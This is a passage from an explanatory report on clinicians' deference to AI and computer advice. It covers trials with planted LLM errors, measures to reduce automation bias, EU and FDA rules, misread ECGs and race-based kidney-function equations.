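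Participants used some judgment in following the advice, making the right decision in 66% of cases, compared with 48% if they had accepted all the advice and 52% if they had rejected it all. More experienced participants distinguished more sharply between right and wrong advice in their ratings, but this finding comes from an exploratory analysis of trust and doesn't establish that they rejected more of the wrong advice.

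### Older models and the systems of late 2026

The models in these experiments were already dated. Qazi and colleagues ran their trial between June and August 2025 with ChatGPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024. CORA used Llama-4 Scout, released in April 2025, because Chanda and colleagues wanted a model that a clinic could run on its own computers. Choudhury and colleagues wrote their cases with GPT-4, released in March 2023, and showed them to participants in August and September 2025. The 2024 trial with 50 physicians also used GPT-4.

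Measured error rates go out of date quickly. When Chanda and colleagues ran CORA with GPT-5, a stronger model from August 2025, it answered 93.0% of their exam questions correctly. On questions drawn from recent case reports, which the models could not have seen in training, GPT-5 scored 80.5% and Llama-4 Scout 62.2%. A clinic with a stronger model should therefore see fewer wrong answers, but some weaknesses may last longer. A researcher who had tested 21 models, including versions of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, told Medical Economics that they remained far worse at listing the possible diagnoses than at naming the final one, with little improvement in the three years since February 2023. Doctors often want help when they are first listing possible diagnoses, because they know least about the patient then.

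Clinicians' responses to wrong answers should change more slowly. Qazi and Choudhury planted the errors in their study, so their results depend less on how good the model was. The share of errors that doctors accept could rise as models improve, because the remaining errors may be more plausible and doctors may grow complacent. Models would then give wrong advice in fewer cases, but doctors would follow it in a larger proportion of them. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), a later trial by the same group, used the newer ChatGPT-5.1.

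However good the model, written cases differ from practice because someone has already chosen the relevant findings and typed them out. In a consultation the doctor decides what to ask, and a wrong suggestion early on could stop her from asking the question that would reveal the error.

### Learning from patients who recover

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports two online experiments with 223 physicians that tested whether doctors who follow wrong advice learn from what happens to their patients. The experiments used no real AI system, so the results don't depend on the quality of any model.

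Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease, "Lyndsay syndrome". An AI had supposedly classified 30 of them as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, the physician saw the label, decided whether to give the drug, and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, whatever their label.

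The physicians gave the drug to 89% of the "high-sensitivity" patients and 56% of the others. From those rates one can work out what a typical physician saw:

| Average number of patients | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Treated | 26.8 | 16.7 |
| Treated and recovered | 18.8 | 11.7 |
| Untreated | 3.2 | 13.3 |
| Untreated and recovered | 0.6 | 2.7 |
| All who recovered | 19.4 | 14.4 |

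More of the "high-sensitivity" patients got better, as the AI had seemed to predict, but only because the physicians had followed the labels and treated more of them. To discover this, a physician had to compare the treated patients in the two groups and notice that about 70% recovered in each group.

Most did not. On a scale from 0 to 100, where the correct answer was 50 for both groups, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 for "high-sensitivity" patients and 51.0 for the rest. They also rated the AI's classification 3.65 out of 5 for reliability, after seeing 60 patients whose recoveries contradicted it. Physicians who thought it less reliable still rated the drug more effective for "high-sensitivity" patients, by about as much as the others did, which is another case in which stated opinions did not predict behaviour.

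Each physician in the first experiment had little evidence. With about 27 and 17 treated patients in the two groups, chance alone would often produce a 14-point difference in recovery rates, so a physician could reasonably have kept believing that the labels meant something. The physicians' error is harder to excuse in the second experiment, where the drug did nothing and 70% of patients recovered with or without it. The 118 physicians still gave it to 78% of "high-sensitivity" patients and 37% of the others, and rated its effectiveness at 67.6 and 47.2 for the two groups, when the correct rating was zero. A typical physician left about 25 patients untreated and saw about 18 of them recover, which should have been enough to show that the drug was not as effective as she thought.

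Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians may have been sensible to defer, since they knew nothing about the disease and probably assumed that someone had validated the AI. Doctors learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to. The experiments also had no group whose labels came from a human, so Zwaan's objection applies here. Vinas and colleagues had found the same pattern in an earlier study of internet volunteers, in which they did not present the classification as the work of an AI, so the label may matter more than its source.

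This failure to learn is most serious for an official reference. Developers replace a language model within months, and its particular errors may disappear with it, but an equation or a threshold can stay in use for years, long enough for each clinician to apply it to thousands of patients. Even that much experience may not reveal its faults, because clinicians have much worse evidence than the physicians in these experiments, who saw every outcome immediately, including those of patients they had not treated. A family doctor may wait years to see whether a patient's kidneys fail, and a nurse whose software clears someone of tuberculosis may never see that person again. If the reference also determines who gets treated, the results can make it look accurate in every clinic. To find out whether its threshold is wrong, a medical body therefore has to follow up patients on both sides of it and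 compare those who received the same treatment.

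## Ways to reduce deference: trials and regulations

A medical body may need years to find and correct a faulty threshold, and until then clinicians have to catch the errors it causes. Researchers have tried to help them by explaining the AI's answers, marking or hiding the doubtful ones, changing whether the clinician or the AI answers first, and telling clinicians who is responsible for the result. They tested these measures on AI advice about written cases and stored images, not on official references.

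### The cost of suspicion

Any of these measures can do harm by discouraging clinicians from following good advice. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, physicians corrected 110 wrong answers by following the system's advice and abandoned only 17 right ones.

If a warning had made these physicians half as likely to change their answers, whatever the advice, it would have prevented eight or nine changes from right to wrong, but also 55 corrections. Even a warning that prevented all 17 changes from right to wrong would have done more harm than good if it had also prevented more than 17 of the 110 corrections.

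A researcher who reports only that clinicians followed wrong advice less often has not shown that patients would benefit. The researcher also needs to report how often clinicians rejected correct advice. Overall accuracy combines the two, but only for the mix of correct and wrong advice in that experiment. Experimenters often plant far more errors than a real system would make, which makes any intervention that increases clinicians' suspicion look more beneficial than it would be in practice.

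### Explanations

Developers often hope that showing clinicians the reason for a model's answer will help them notice when the reason is bad. Jabbour and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*. They asked 457 hospital clinicians to use written cases and chest X-rays to diagnose patients who had breathing failure. Predictions from a deliberately biased model lowered the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points. When the clinicians also saw heatmaps as explanations, their accuracy still fell by about 9 points, and the small difference could have been due to chance.

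The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes another experiment, in which heatmaps added little to accuracy. Thirty-five neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided, 87.7% with an AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a heatmap.

A language model can give its reasons in words, which are easier to follow than a heatmap. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, compared four ways of presenting an AI's diagnosis of a skin photograph. (*Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.) The 623 lay participants had to tell melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. Each of them judged 12 photographs, and the AI was wrong about two. The table gives the change in their accuracy, in percentage points, after they saw the AI's answer:

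| What the participant saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The more a type of explanation helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. The explanations apparently made people follow the AI more without helping them tell when it was right. Written explanations still gave the largest overall gain, because the AI was right about 10 of the 12 photographs. If the figures in the table held at other error rates, a written explanation would be better than a diagnosis alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time.

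Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians on the harder task of naming up to three possible skin diseases. Wrong advice barely changed their accuracy, no matter how the AI explained it. In the MIT News article *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Zewe reports that clinicians "caught AI errors".

That conclusion is too generous. Working alone, these physicians put the right disease first only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen far even if they had followed every wrong suggestion. They also seem to have passed over a lot of good advice. With the AI's help, their first choice was right about 33% of the time, although the AI was right in about 80% of cases. Some may have listed its answer second or third, since their top three included the right disease about 60% of the time.

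The 320 medical students who did the same task relied on the AI more than the physicians did, which is better evidence that expertise protects people. Zewe also reports that physicians did best when the AI gave a prediction without an explanation. In the preprint, they gained about eight points less with written explanations, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance. Written explanations did bring physicians' confidence closer to their accuracy than it was without AI.

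### Marking or hiding doubtful answers

A warning is more useful if it appears mainly on wrong answers. Qazi and colleagues tested a warning after their first trial showed that physicians with 20 hours of AI training still followed planted errors. They posted the new trial in June 2026. In it, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors.

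The researchers told one group how accurate ChatGPT had been on benchmark tests. Next to each recommendation, they showed this group an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour, both based on the average of ratings from three language models from different families. Physicians who saw these nudges scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than those who saw the recommendations alone (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The gain is about half the size of the drop that flawed advice caused in the first trial, though the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. Because the group saw both the benchmark figure and the traffic light, it is unclear which of them caused the gain.

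The primary result also doesn't show whether physicians wrongly rejected more good advice, because it averages the sound and flawed cases together. If the nudges raised scores by 20 points on flawed cases and lowered them by 5 on sound ones (invented figures), the average gain would be 7.5 points, very close to the actual result. In a clinic where only one recommendation in ten was flawed, the same nudges would lower the average score by 2.5 points.

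The traffic light may also work less well in a clinic than it did in the study. Qazi and colleagues planted the errors, so the other three models were not especially likely to make the same ones. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may make the same mistake and give it a green light. A physician who trusts the colour would then be more confident in the wrong answer than if she had seen no colour.

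A developer can instead hide an AI's doubtful answers. Researchers explored this option with 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals. Each clinician checked 200 knee MRI scans for a torn ligament, once with the AI and once without it, with two weeks between the rounds. The AI raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%.

The display already showed the AI's confidence and a colour, and the researchers had warned the clinicians not to rely on low-confidence answers. When the AI was wrong, clinicians who had been right on their own gave a wrong answer with the AI about 24% of the time. This happened most often when the AI's stated confidence was 25%. The researchers later interviewed 20 of the clinicians, and all denied that the AI had misled them.

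The researchers then estimated what would have happened if the AI had withheld its answer on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead:

| In 8,000 readings | AI answer always shown | AI answer hidden on 16 scans |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers lost to wrong advice | 132 | 77 |
| Wrong answers corrected by right advice | 833 | 806 |
| All mistakes | 290 | 265 |

It is useful to report both the harm such a measure prevents and the help it loses. With the answers hidden, the system misled clinicians 42% less often and corrected them only 3% less often. However, the researchers only simulated this arrangement, by substituting each clinician's unaided reading for the 16 scans. They also used the same readings to choose which answers to hide, so the benefit would probably be smaller on new scans. Clinicians who know that a system hides its doubtful answers may also trust the remaining ones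 more.

The approach works when a machine's errors fall mostly among its uncertain answers. It would do little for the bodybuilder whose muscle mass lowers his eGFR, because his result can be well below 60 without seeming any less certain than other patients' results.

### Who answers first

Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians decide before seeing the AI's answer, which should make them less anchored to it, but they found no difference in final accuracy between people who gave their own answer first and people who saw the AI's first. In Pesapane's mammography experiment, radiologists followed wrong AI grades about as often whether they made their own grades before or after seeing them.

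Xu and colleagues did find that physicians were more often "deferential" when the AI went first. The increase was largest, at 19 points, when the AI gave a written explanation. Columbia DBMI treats this as a weak point in physicians' resilience. But with 153 physicians spread over eight versions of the experiment, 19 points is about four people. The study also counted physicians as deferential if they were right only when the AI was right. The cases were so hard that a physician who ignored the AI would usually have missed the two or three it got wrong, and so could have been counted as deferential too.

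Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested whether the AI should give its opinion before or after the physician, with 70 US physicians. They instructed a version of GPT-4 to present its analysis alongside the physician's, point out disagreements and criticise each diagnosis. Each physician had an hour for up to six written cases. Average scores were 85% when the AI gave the first opinion, 82% when it gave the second, and 75% when physicians used only ordinary resources.

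The trial was too small to detect a three-point difference between physicians who saw the AI's opinion first and those who committed to their own answer first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. Committing to an answer may have made the others slower to accept good advice. The AI alone averaged 87%, so accepting more of its advice would probably have been a good policy in this experiment.

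Everett and colleagues planted no errors in the AI's advice, so their trial can't show whether answering before or after consulting the AI protects physicians better against wrong advice. Among physicians who answered first, scores for the diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after they consulted the AI. Some of these changes may have come from thinking about the case again.

Everett and colleagues also conclude from the trial that the AI sometimes anchored on the physician's answer, even though they had instructed it to disregard that answer. The physicians who went first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. In a sample of these cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A physician might mistake such agreement for independent confirmation. Hospitals could avoid this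 by giving the model only the case and comparing the two answers afterwards.

Even if answering first doesn't improve accuracy, it records what the clinician thought before she saw the machine's answer. Without that record, a hospital can't tell whether she deferred to the machine or had already reached the same answer.

### Who is responsible

Hospitals often respond to the risk of automation bias by telling doctors that they remain fully responsible. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether such statements help. They randomly assigned licensed physicians in China to four groups and analysed results from 96 of them, 24 per group. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases, then saw advice from GPT-5.2 and could revise any diagnosis that differed from it.

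One group read that the physician bore full responsibility, and another read that she shared it equally with the AI's developers. A "dynamic" group received reminders about responsibility whenever the physician and the AI disagreed. The control group received no message about responsibility.

| Group | Final accuracy |
|---|---|
| Reminders at disagreement | 71.7% |
| Full responsibility | 59.6% |
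| No message | 59.2% |
| Equal responsibility | 49.6% |

The reminders raised diagnostic accuracy by 12.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 4.3 to 20.7), or about one extra correct diagnosis in every eight cases. Telling physicians that they were fully responsible made almost no difference. Equal responsibility may have lowered accuracy, but the result was not statistically significant.

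Liu and Wu suggest that reminders at the moment of disagreement reduce automation bias, but physicians who received them agreed with the AI more and changed their answers more than the control group did. The reminders seem to have improved accuracy while increasing deference. That could be good if physicians became better at recognising sound advice, but the equal-responsibility group changed its answers about as much and had the lowest accuracy. The accuracy figures combine cases of right and wrong advice, so they don't show whether the reminders made physicians more discerning. Each group had only 24 physicians, so another team should repeat the experiment before hospitals rely on it.

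Liu and Wu acknowledge that reminders may also lose their effect once doctors have seen hundreds of them. The doctors in this experiment faced no lawsuit or disciplinary hearing, so it provides little evidence of how real liability would affect them.

### European and American rules

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, and disregard or reverse it. The article mentions automation bias by name and requires companies to enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the output, particularly when a system makes recommendations for a person to decide on. Under Article 26, a hospital that uses such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

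Under EU law, AI in a medical device counts as high-risk if the device needs an independent safety assessment. The duties for high-risk AI were originally due to apply to such devices in August 2027. According to the National Law Review (July 2026), an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed this to 2 August 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission had also proposed to stop applying these requirements directly to medical devices, which would weaken the duties if lawmakers agree.

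The evidence so far suggests that making clinicians aware of AI errors does little to reduce deference. The clinicians who read the knee scans had heard a warning and seen examples of the AI's mistakes, but its wrong answers still misled them. Giving clinicians the authority to disregard a result is more promising, particularly for those who disagree privately but think they have to comply, though it helps only if they can use that authority without being penalized.

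In the United States, the law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. To qualify, the software must let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't have to rely primarily on those recommendations. Software that analyses medical images does not qualify. In its 2022 guidance on the exemption, FDA cited automation bias as a reason to regulate software that gives a single specific answer or supports urgent decisions. FDA relaxed the guidance in January 2026. It no longer intends to enforce the device rules against software that gives one recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate, if the software meets the other conditions.

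The exemption depends on the assumption that clinicians who can review the basis for a recommendation will notice when it is wrong. Chanda and colleagues' results cast doubt on this, because their physicians often gave up a correct answer when an extract seemed to support a wrong one.

#### References that official bodies endorse

Neither Article 14 nor the FDA guidance specifically addresses scores or thresholds that a medical body has endorsed. The AI Act probably does not cover a kidney equation, because its definition of AI is not meant to include software that only applies a fixed formula. The Act would cover tuberculosis software that a European hospital used as a medical device, but the duties would fall on the company and the hospital, not on the body that recommended the software or its threshold.

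In the United States, official backing may even make software less likely to be regulated. The law lists clinical practice guidelines among the medical information that exempt software may analyse. A program that applies a published guideline can easily show clinicians the basis for its recommendations, which helps it qualify for the exemption. But clinicians may feel less free to reject a recommendation when they can see that it comes from a national guideline, especially if a payment or quality target depends on following it.

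Both sets of rules address whether a clinician can disagree with software, but not what happens when she is really disagreeing with the official body behind it. A formal right of review may achieve little then. For example, pathologists who use AIM-NASH accept or reject every score, but the machine's score stands if they disagree with it by one point.

A medical body that recommends a reference could reduce deference by publishing how often the reference is wrong in different groups of patients, and by naming the groups for whom clinicians should distrust it, as KDIGO does for creatinine. It could also ask health plans to count a documented override as meeting the target. A family doctor who thought an eGFR of 57 was normal for her patient could then record her reason and meet the target without entering a diagnosis she doesn't believe.

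## Records from routine care: computer-read electrocardiograms

An electrocardiogram, or ECG, is a trace of the heart's electrical activity, recorded through electrodes on the skin. The machine that records it usually prints a diagnosis above the trace. Doctors have long been allowed and expected to overrule that diagnosis when it is wrong, and experts have told them to check it since at least the 1970s. Hospitals and clinics keep the traces and the patients' charts, so researchers can later measure how often doctors caught the machine's mistakes.

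### How the machine reaches a diagnosis

A conventional program finds the waves that make up each heartbeat, measures their size and spacing, and applies rules written by people. *The emerging role of artificial intelligence enabled electrocardiograms in healthcare* gives the example of a machine that prints "first degree heart block" if the electrical signal takes more than 200 milliseconds to pass from the upper to the lower chambers of the heart.

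Atrial fibrillation is harder to detect. The upper chambers quiver instead of contracting, so the heartbeat is irregular and there is no P wave, the small bump that normally comes before each beat. In atrial flutter, a related disorder, the upper chambers beat regularly but far too fast. Both can cause strokes, so doctors often prescribe anticoagulants, drugs that prevent clots but can cause serious bleeding. A program can mistake other rhythms for fibrillation if early beats make the pulse irregular and the P waves are too small for it to detect. The doctor can check for P waves because the trace is on the same page as the diagnosis.

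Computers began reading ECGs around 1960. According to *Automated ECG Report as a Factor in the Clinical Decision Pathway*, an evaluation in 1976 found the programs about 80% accurate and concluded that an experienced physician should check their readings. Shah and Rubin (2007) wrote in *Errors in the computerized electrocardiogram interpretation of cardiac rhythm* that computers read more than 100 million ECGs a year. In their sample of 2,112 ECGs, the computer got the rhythm right 88% of the time.

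Reported error rates for automatic electrocardiogram readings differ between health-check centres, general hospitals and heart hospitals, according to a Japanese task force's *Expert consensus document on automated diagnosis of the electrocardiogram*. The task force found no reliable large-scale figure. In *The most common errors in automatic ECG interpretation*, Kraik, Dykiert and colleagues (2025) found mistakes in about 39% of the automatic readings of 526 patients.

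### Three studies of stored traces

Researchers measure deference retrospectively by having experts reread stored ECGs that the computer labelled as atrial fibrillation. When the experts reject the label, the researchers check the patient's chart to see whether the doctor corrected it and which drugs and tests followed. The doctors did not know that anyone would later review their readings.

In *Misdiagnosis of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences*, Bogun, Anh and colleagues (2004) reviewed 2,298 ECGs that a computer had labelled as atrial fibrillation, from 1,085 hospital patients. The label was wrong on 442 ECGs (19%), from 382 patients (35%). The share of patients is higher because those with wrong labels had fewer labelled ECGs each. For a doctor who sees the label on a patient's only ECG, 35% is probably the better estimate of how often it is wrong.

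In 92 of the 382 patients, the doctor who ordered the ECG did not correct the label. Among all 382 patients, 39 received inappropriate treatment, including anticoagulants and drugs to control the heart's rhythm, and 90 had unnecessary tests. Forty-three were given a final diagnosis of paroxysmal (intermittent) atrial fibrillation. That diagnosis is hard to disprove because doctors expect a normal ECG between episodes.

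Two later studies used similar methods. *Erroneous computer electrocardiogram interpretation of atrial fibrillation and its clinical consequences* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2012) used hospital ECGs. *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter* (Lindow, Kron and colleagues, 2019) covered all 31 primary care centres in a region of southern Sweden in the first half of 2016.

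| | Hospital, 2004 | Hospital, 2012 | Swedish primary care, 2016 data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECGs with the label | 2,298 | 938 | 988 (including flutter) |
| Wrong labels | 442 (19%) | 98 (10%) | 89 (9%) |
| Errors left uncorrected | 92 of 382 patients (24%) | 17 of 217 errors (8%) | 36 of 77 patients (47%) |
| Consequences | 39 patients given needless drugs | Some needless tests or treatment, no serious harm | 12 patients given needless anticoagulants, no major bleeding |

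The 8% in the 2012 study is much lower than the other two figures partly because it measures something different. Bae and colleagues had two cardiologists reread 10,279 ECGs, regardless of the computer's reading, and found 1,057 that involved atrial fibrillation. The computer had wrongly reported it on 98 of these and missed it on 119. The 8% is the 17 uncorrected cases out of all 217 errors. If all 17 were false reports, doctors left 17% of the false reports uncorrected, which is closer to the 24% that Bogun and colleagues found. Bae and colleagues also counted an error as corrected if the computer got the rhythm right on a repeat ECG, so some of the corrections came from the computer rather than from doctors.

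#### The Swedish family doctors

The Swedish program wrongly labeled 89 of the 13,011 patients who had an ECG in those six months as having fibrillation or flutter. That is fewer than 1% of patients, but because most patients had neither disorder, about one in eleven of the program's fibrillation and flutter labels was wrong. Flutter labels were much less reliable, with 34% wrong compared with 7% of fibrillation labels.

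Doctors had recorded their own reading for 77 of the 89 patients. They accepted the wrong label in 36 cases and corrected it in 41. Lindow and colleagues attribute the low correction rate to primary care doctors' more limited training in ECGs, and add that several of the errors were hard to spot. Nearly half of the patients with a wrong label had come for a routine visit, for example about blood pressure or diabetes, and only 3% because of palpitations. Few therefore had a symptom suggesting a disturbed rhythm before the computer reading.

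In nine cases the doctor consulted a cardiologist, who corrected the label every time. These doctors must have had some doubt already to ask, so consultation doesn't help when a doctor accepts the label without question.

Of the 36 patients whose doctors accepted the label, as many as a third (12) started anticoagulants because of it. None had a major bleed, but the group was too small to show much about how safe the mistake was. Lindow and colleagues cite a rate of 2.9 to 4.3 major bleeds per 100 patients treated for a year. At that rate, 12 patients would together have about one every two or three years. Five of the 12 later received the correct diagnosis, either at follow-up or from the regional service that supervises anticoagulant treatment.

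### Knowing the patient

The treating doctor has evidence that isn't on the trace. She may know whether the patient has had fibrillation before, and she can feel the pulse or repeat the ECG if the label seems odd. A specialist who receives only the trace usually reads it better but has none of this other evidence.

Lindow and colleagues propose that experts at the anticoagulation service reread the ECG of every patient who starts treatment. These experts would probably catch many of the needless prescriptions, since the cardiologists whom the Swedish doctors consulted corrected every wrong label they saw. The check would be well worth having, but the correction would come after the family doctor had told the patient that she had a heart disorder.

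#### A tremor that looked like flutter

In *Global Pseudo-Atrial Flutter on Electrocardiogram and the Importance of Clinical Correlation*, Jagadish and Hiremagalur (2023) describe how a computer-read ECG led to treatment. A 73-year-old American woman with Parkinson's disease saw her primary care provider about depression and anxiety. The clinic took a routine ECG, and the machine printed "atrial flutter". Staff repeated the test during the same visit, with the same result. The provider prescribed the anticoagulant apixaban twice a day and referred her to a cardiology clinic.

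Three weeks later, the cardiology team noticed that both her arms were trembling. The waves on her trace were also sharper and more varied than flutter waves should be. The team asked her to press her hands firmly against the examination table and took another ECG, which was normal. When she relaxed her arms, the flutter pattern came back, because the machine had been recording her tremor.

The provider sensibly repeated the test, but the repeat could not expose the mistake because the same tremor disturbed both recordings and the same program read them. The useful evidence was in the patient's medical history and the tremor in her arms. Such evidence protects a patient only if somebody considers it when reading the trace.

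Wang, Seow and colleagues (2017), in *Rhythmic chaos*, report three such cases from Singapore and say that cardiologists often receive referrals for patients whom a computer has wrongly diagnosed with atrial fibrillation. A false diagnosis can lead to procedures as well as tablets. Aboulmaaty (2026), in *When the ECG Misleads*, describes a patient who had a catheter ablation, which destroys small areas of heart tissue, for fibrillation that turned out to be electrical interference on a portable recorder. She doesn't attribute the original reading to a computer, and doctors can evidently make this mistake without one.

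### Newer programs and AI readers

The error rates from 2004 and 2012 are out of date because manufacturers have since revised their programs many times. *Factors associated with physician modifications to automated ECG interpretations* (2025) analyzed 159,630 ECGs recorded between 2011 and 2023. Physicians changed about 30% of the automated readings, and did so more often when the reading came from an older version of the program.

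Physicians with less than 15 years' experience changed 24.7% of readings, those with 16 to 23 years changed 41.5%, and those with more than 36 years changed 28.4%. The least experienced may have deferred more, as novices did in the experiments with images, but the most experienced changed only slightly more readings than the least experienced. Without an independent reading of each ECG, one can't tell whether a physician who changes fewer readings is missing errors or making fewer unnecessary edits.

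Some newer programs use neural networks instead of written rules. In 2019 the emergency physician Stephen Smith and his colleagues reported that such a program diagnosed atrial fibrillation better than a conventional one, even after a physician had checked the conventional program's reading. When the conventional program was wrong, the physician corrected the error only 62% of the time, a rate between those that Lindow and Bogun found.

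*Improving Arrhythmia Diagnostics in Primary Care* tested an AI reader called PMcardio on 980 primary care ECGs that a conventional program had labelled as fibrillation or flutter. The conventional program was wrong about 89 of them (91% accuracy), while PMcardio was wrong about roughly 59 (94% accuracy). Because every ECG already carried the label, the test could not show whether PMcardio finds fibrillation that the conventional program misses. Some of PMcardio's errors may also have been missed cases, such as real fibrillation read as normal.

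AI may also change which errors reach the doctor. DeepRhythmAI reads the long recordings that patients make at home, a job that technicians usually do. Hospital Healthcare, a trade publication, reports that the AI detected 98.6% of critical rhythm disorders, compared with 80.3% for technicians. But it raised 12 false alarms per 1,000 days of recording, compared with five for technicians. If hospitals drop the technicians and send the AI's reports straight to doctors, they will miss dangerous rhythms in far fewer patients, but doctors will have more than twice as many false alarms to catch.

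These tests measured the AI's accuracy, not how doctors responded to its mistakes. The nearest recent evidence on doctors' responses comes from a questionnaire study of 196 Israeli doctors. *Primary Care Physicians' Interpretation of Smartwatch ECGs in Atrial Fibrillation* (Avidan, Weizman and colleagues, 2026) found that they were far more likely to misread a watch's ECG when the watch had mislabelled it, though the mislabelled traces may also have been harder to read.

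### What the charts leave out

Researchers who reread ECGs rely on experts for the ground truth, and experts disagree. In *Reliability of single-lead electrocardiogram interpretation to detect atrial fibrillation*, one cardiologist diagnosed fibrillation in 72 of 190 people and another in only 50. Those single-lead recordings were probably harder to judge than standard twelve-lead ECGs. The Swedish experts settled their diagnoses by consensus, but they knew that the computer had labelled every trace as fibrillation or flutter. A third expert then checked only the labels that seemed wrong. If the computer's label influenced the first two readers, they may have accepted some wrong labels that nobody checked again.

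As in the reader studies, a doctor who gives the same wrong answer as the computer may have reached it on her own. Lindow and colleagues describe an experiment in which Tsai and colleagues gave hospital residents ECGs that the computer had misread. The residents read 57% of them correctly without the computer's reading and 48% with it, so they would have made most of their mistakes anyway. A doctor can also correct the computer's label and still be influenced by it. Southern and Arnsten (2009), in *The effect of erroneous computer interpretation of ECGs on resident decision making*, found that wrong computer readings changed the treatments residents chose without changing how they read the ECG.

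The largest gap in these records is the number of mistakes that the computer prevented. When it correctly reports atrial fibrillation and the doctor agrees, the chart looks the same whether or not she would have seen it herself. The Swedish program gave 899 correct labels, and the doctors are known to have accepted 36 wrong ones. If they would have missed more than 36 of the 899 without the label, or about 4%, the program prevented more mistakes than the doctors failed to catch. That seems plausible for family doctors with limited training in ECGs. In Tsai's experiment, correct computer readings raised the residents' accuracy from 53% to 68%.

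Counting every mistake would not show whether the computer's label helped patients, because a missed case can lead to a stroke, while a false diagnosis can lead to bleeding from unneeded anticoagulants. To measure the benefit, a hospital would have to hide the label from randomly chosen doctors and compare their patients' outcomes with those of the other doctors' patients.

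## Changes to official equations: kidney function, lung function and bone density

When a medical body replaces an equation, researchers can study how the equation influences doctors without hiding anything from them. On the day a laboratory switches, its patients have the same kidneys and the same creatinine as the day before, but some of them get a different eGFR and move into a different category. If doctors then treat those patients differently, the new eGFR has influenced the doctors' decisions. Researchers call this a natural experiment because someone else's decision created the comparison they would otherwise have had to set up.

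Many studies of new equations don't measure how doctors respond to them. In a reclassification study, researchers run stored measurements through the old and new equations and count the patients who change category. *Impact of Race-Free Glomerular Filtration Rate Estimations on CKD Prevalence* (Oliver, Nee and colleagues, 2024) did this with blood tests from 1,502,607 adults in the US Military Health System. This count shows how many patients a new equation could affect if everyone followed it. To find out whether doctors follow it, researchers have to compare referrals and treatments before and after the switch.

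### The multiplier for Black patients

For about two decades, the main American eGFR equations gave Black patients a higher result than other patients of the same age and sex with the same creatinine. *Use of Race in Kidney Function Estimation* (Mohottige, Olabisi and Boulware, 2023) traces the practice to the 1999 MDRD equation, whose developers had directly measured filtration in 1,628 people with kidney disease. Black participants tended to have more creatinine than white participants whose kidneys filtered equally well. Because the equation treats high creatinine as a sign of poor filtration, it would have underestimated Black participants' filtration without an adjustment for race.

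The developers corrected for this with a multiplier, which was 1.21 in the version that laboratories adopted. Its successor, the 2009 CKD-EPI equation, used 1.159 because Black participants' measured filtration was on average 15.9% higher than that of others with the same creatinine, age and sex.

The difference was real in those studies, but nobody established its cause. The MDRD developers suggested greater muscle mass, citing studies that Mohottige and colleagues consider badly flawed. Diet could also have contributed. Study staff had assigned race by skin colour, and counted Hispanic and Asian participants as white. The multiplier applied an average from particular American studies to every patient whom a clinic recorded as Black. Equations that included it later performed poorly in South Africa and Ghana, and overestimated kidney function in two groups of people of African ancestry living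 in Europe.

Laboratories typically printed two results, one for patients who identified as Black or African American and one for everyone else, according to HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026). A report might give 52 for Black patients and 45 for everyone else. A doctor with a Black patient could see the lower number, but it was labeled as applying to other people. The laboratory had calculated both numbers from the same blood sample, leaving the multiplier out of one, so the lower number was not an independent check on the higher one.

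### A cut-off of 20

The multiplier mattered most for patients close to a threshold. In the United States, waiting time is one of the most important factors in who gets a kidney from a deceased donor. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the rules for the national waiting list. Under its rule for adults, quoted by Howell (2023) in *6 Month Waiting Time Modification/ 1 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, waiting time begins when a registered patient has a filtration rate of 20 or less, or when the patient starts regular dialysis, if that is earlier.

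Suppose the 2009 equation gives two women, one white and one Black, an estimate of 18 before any multiplier. The white woman starts to gain waiting time as soon as she registers. The laboratory multiplies the Black woman's estimate by 1.159 and reports 20.9, so she gains no waiting time. The older equation would have given her a result of 21.8.

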